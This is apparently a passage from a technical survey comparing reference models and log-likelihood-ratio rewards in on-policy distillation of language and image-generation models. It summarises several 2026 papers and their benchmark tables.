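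Raising λ to 1.5 made training less stable and sometimes lowered the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose ratio is excessively large. Answers also grew longer as λ rose, possibly because of the ratio's length bias. A ratio between models of the same size can therefore still have both problems.

### Which model to use as the reference

When the teacher is larger than the student, there are two natural references, and they give different rewards whenever λ is not 1. One is the student's starting model, which Yang and colleagues call its base model even though in their experiments it has already had instruction tuning. The other is the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. The two rewards are related by

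log(teacher / student's start) = log(teacher / teacher before RL) + log(teacher before RL / student's start)

The left-hand side is a mixed contrast. On the right, the ratio of the teacher to its earlier version is an alignment contrast, and the ratio of the two starting models is, at least approximately, a capability contrast. The reward includes the capability contrast when the reference is the student's starting model. Switching the reference to the teacher's earlier version removes it, which Yang and colleagues call "reward correction". They argue that the mixed reward is noisier because the two starting models differ in knowledge and capacity.

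Their objective can also be written as

maximise: (λ − 1) × average of log(teacher / reference) − KL(student, teacher)

When λ is 1.25, the capability contrast therefore has a weight of only 0.25. The student can still learn the larger teacher's skills despite the correction, because the KL term pulls it towards the teacher.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on the four mathematics sets for students of two sizes. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 59.7.

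| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| λ = 1.25, student's start as reference | 25.4 | 45.3 |

The mixed reward improved on plain distillation by 2.3 points for the smaller student and 2.7 for the larger one. A mixed contrast can therefore be a useful training signal without any correction, at least in mathematics, where greater skill and better answers should mostly go together.

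Yang and colleagues could not test the correction with this teacher because they had no access to its version from before reinforcement learning. They tested it instead with their own 4-billion-parameter teachers and the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the student. Reward correction consistently improved the results at λ = 1.25 on both mathematics and code. The experiment covers only one pair of sizes and different teachers, so it doesn't show how much the correction would have improved the results in the last row of the table.

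Removing the capability contrast helped even on problems with right answers. This may be because, as in the normal model when m is 1, the capability margin points the right way on average but adds more noise than information.

The correction also increases the compute needed for training. Plain distillation needs no reference model, while any other value of λ requires this third model to score every answer. If scoring compute is roughly proportional to parameter count, this step takes about 2.4 times as much compute with the 4-billion-parameter reference as with the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

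### Taking the student out of the reward

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of the teacher to its own base model as the main reward. The student still writes the answers, but its log-probability no longer appears in the reward. The teacher and its base model are the same size, so the reward is an alignment contrast covering everything the teacher learned after pre-training.

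Heo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately wrong answer claiming that water cooled from 5°C to −5°C turns into steam. The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave the words "into steam" a low probability, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student gave them an even lower one. The teacher's log-probability minus the student's was therefore positive on those words, and plain distillation would have encouraged the error. The teacher's log-probability minus the base model's was negative, because tuning had made the teacher more sensitive to the mistake. Another language model generated the wrong answers for this example and two others, and Heo and colleagues curated them by hand, so the examples show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

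In plain distillation, the reward disappears once the student matches the teacher. The alignment contrast, here the ratio of the teacher to its base, doesn't depend on the student, so it would keep pushing in the same direction after the student had caught up. Heo and colleagues therefore compare each token's ratio with the average ratio under the student's own probabilities, and use the result only in combination with the ordinary teacher-minus-student signal. Each token must also pass a check that the two signals agree in sign.

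*On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on problems in three languages, again with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The table shows the new reward's gain over plain distillation, in points, averaged over two benchmarks in non-thinking mode.

| Student | English | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
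| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

These gains are consistent with Yang and colleagues' argument for removing the capability contrast. But the reference alone may not explain them, because the method also adds the averaging step and the test for agreement.

The new reward also changed which language the students answered in. When the training problems were all in English, the 1.7-billion-parameter student replied to Korean problems in Korean only 48.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% after plain distillation. For Japanese, the figures were 29.6% and 40.5%. The same happened in thinking mode, where the student reasons at length before its final answer. Training on problems in all three languages mostly solved this, with rates above 90% in both modes. An alignment contrast rewards whatever the teacher's tuning changed, which may include more than the skill one wants to transfer.

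### A teacher from another family

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also compares references. Its own method sets the strength of each update using the ratio of the student to the student's base model, which is an alignment contrast at the smaller size. The method applies an update only if this ratio and the teacher-minus-student difference have the same sign after the average of each is subtracted.

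They compared this method with plain distillation and with G-OPD at λ = 1.25, using the student's starting model as the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests.

| Teacher and student | Plain distillation | G-OPD, student's start as reference | Student over own base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B | 42.87 | 47.08 | 52.64 |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 1.7B | 43.15 | 44.97 | 53.14 |
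| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 4B | 62.79 | 67.10 | 70.55 |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 8B | 65.74 | 67.04 | 76.11 |
| MiMo 7B, Qwen3 1.7B | 50.65 | 44.40 | 59.29 |

The mixed reward again improved on plain distillation, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, when the teachers came from the student's own family, but it lost 6.25 points with MiMo, a model from a different family. The ratio of MiMo to the small Qwen model reflects differences in training data and style as well as in size and tuning, and G-OPD amplifies all of them. This result fits Xu and colleagues' advice to stay within one family, but it comes from a single pairing.

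Fang and colleagues never used the teacher's own earlier version as the reference, so they did not test reward correction. Their method's lead over plain distillation also isn't due to the choice of ratio alone. With the Qwen teachers, for instance, only their method had an additional limit on large updates. All three methods had this limit in the MiMo comparison, where the lead was still 8.64 points.

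They also examined where the models differ by sorting the tokens in 8,192 of the 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics answers into groups, including one for style, such as "finally" and formatting marks, and one for mathematics, such as numbers and operators. The average absolute difference between the 4-billion-parameter teacher and the student was 1.226 on style tokens, about 3.5 times the 0.347 on mathematical tokens. Plain distillation therefore makes its largest updates, on average, where the two models differ in style.

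The difference in size isn't the only source of this pattern, so matching the two models' sizes would not stop a log-likelihood ratio from rewarding style. The student and its base model are the same size, yet the difference between them was even more concentrated on style, with a ratio of 4.1. Requiring the teacher to agree lowered this to 3.1.

When Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's check, the student's score fell to zero on all six tests. Its answers were 5 to 13 tokens long and contained no reasoning. The reward was now the student's own distance from its base, so each round of training reinforced whatever the previous round had changed, useful or not. This collapse is specific to ratios whose numerator is the model being trained, but it shows how badly an alignment contrast can fail when nothing outside it limits the optimisation.

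### A deliberately degraded reference

Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DreOPD*, argue for a worse reference instead of a better-matched one. They work on image generation with flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the image should change. The student's target is

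teacher velocity + (λ − 1) × (teacher velocity − reference velocity)

This is the same extrapolation as in G-OPD. If the reference is very close to the teacher, the difference is small and gives only a weak direction. Lin and colleagues therefore degrade the reference slightly to make the difference larger.

Their theoretical argument depends on how the degraded model differs from the pre-trained one. Let r be the reward for an image. They assume that the pre-trained model, the teacher and the degraded reference all belong to the family

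probability of an image is proportional to pre-trained probability × exp(ρ × r/β)

The pre-trained model has ρ = 0, the teacher has ρ = 1, and the degraded reference has some negative ρ. Degradation then makes low-reward images more likely and changes nothing else, so it lies exactly along the reward direction. The model obtained by extrapolation belongs to the same family, with a strength of

1 + (λ − 1) × (1 − ρ)

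When λ is 1.25, this strength is 1.25 with the pre-trained model as the reference and 1.5 with a reference whose ρ is −1. Keeping the pre-trained reference and raising λ to 1.5 would also give a strength of 1.5. Under the paper's assumption, degrading the reference is equivalent to raising λ, so the theory doesn't explain why degrading the reference should work better.

Lin and colleagues degraded the reference by rounding its predicted velocities to 8 bits. This raised the average of seven rescaled image scores from 0.9841 to 0.9939. The gain was clearest in text rendering, where the score rose from 0.928 to 0.936. Rounding to 4 bits instead lowered that score to 0.923. They warn that if the reference is degraded too much, its difference from the teacher may reflect the damage rather than anything relevant to the task.

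It is unclear whether a larger λ would have done as well. According to the paper, the test of different λ values used the original reference, but the scores at λ = 1.25 match those reported elsewhere in the paper for the degraded one. The evidence for mild degradation is also mixed. Adding a very small amount of random noise to the reference lowered the average, while adding ten times as much raised it slightly.

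Using a small language model as the degraded version of a large one would satisfy the assumption only if the capability contrast were proportional to the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The capability margin would then be a fixed positive multiple of the alignment margin, so adding it would make every margin larger without changing the ranking of any pair. The degraded reference would strengthen a training signal but would not label finished answers more accurately. If the proportionality held only roughly, the small model would also add noise, which is Yang and colleagues' reason for removing it.

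### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to compare models of the same size. For a large tuned model, this means using its pre-tuning version as the denominator, which removes the capability contrast entirely. But developers don't always release that version, and scoring answers with a second large model takes more compute. Fang and colleagues match sizes by using two small models, but the ratio then reflects only what the small model learned from its tuning.

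If the only model available for the denominator is small, one can try to subtract the capability contrast from the mixed ratio. Without the large base model, one has to estimate that contrast from another pair, perhaps an older large and small model from the same family.

The estimate of the capability margin would have to be very good. In the normal model with m at 0, the mixed contrast is 67% accurate. If the estimate has the same mean and spread as the true margin, has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and is independent of the alignment margin, subtracting it raises accuracy to 77%. This is still below the 84% for the alignment contrast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the subtraction adds as much noise as it removes, so accuracy stays at 67%.

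With all three models available, one can keep both contrasts and weight them separately:

score = alignment contrast + w × capability contrast

In the normal model, the best weight is m/4. The table compares it with the equal weights that a mixed contrast imposes.

| Mean capability margin (m) | Equal weights | Best weight (w) | Accuracy at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | −0.25 | 87% |
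| 0 | 67% | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 81% | 0.25 | 87% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.5 | 92% |

The result in every row is at least as good as with the alignment contrast alone. The capability contrast is useful even when it points the wrong way, as long as one knows this and gives it a negative weight. But the best weight changes with the domain, so choosing it requires some human-labelled answers from each domain and a way to recognise which domain a prompt belongs to. A weight of 0.25 learned from mathematics would lower accuracy on the requests in the top row from 84% to 75%.

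In distillation, an outside reward can also check the ratio. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that keeps a correct answer only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong answer only if the teacher gives it a lower one. This prevents the student from unlearning a correct solution merely because the teacher is less likely to write it. However, the method needs a way to check answers, and it discards the teacher's feedback on every answer it doesn't keep.

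*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes a finer check, which weights each token the teacher suggests by how much choosing it would change the student's expected reward. For example, a large teacher might favour a proof method that a small student can't complete, and the token that begins it would then receive a negative weight. The paper shows that plain distillation can raise or lower the average reward, depending on whether the teacher's choices suit the student. However, the check requires estimates of expected reward partway through an answer. For open-ended requests, that requires a reward model, which the log-likelihood ratio was supposed to replace.
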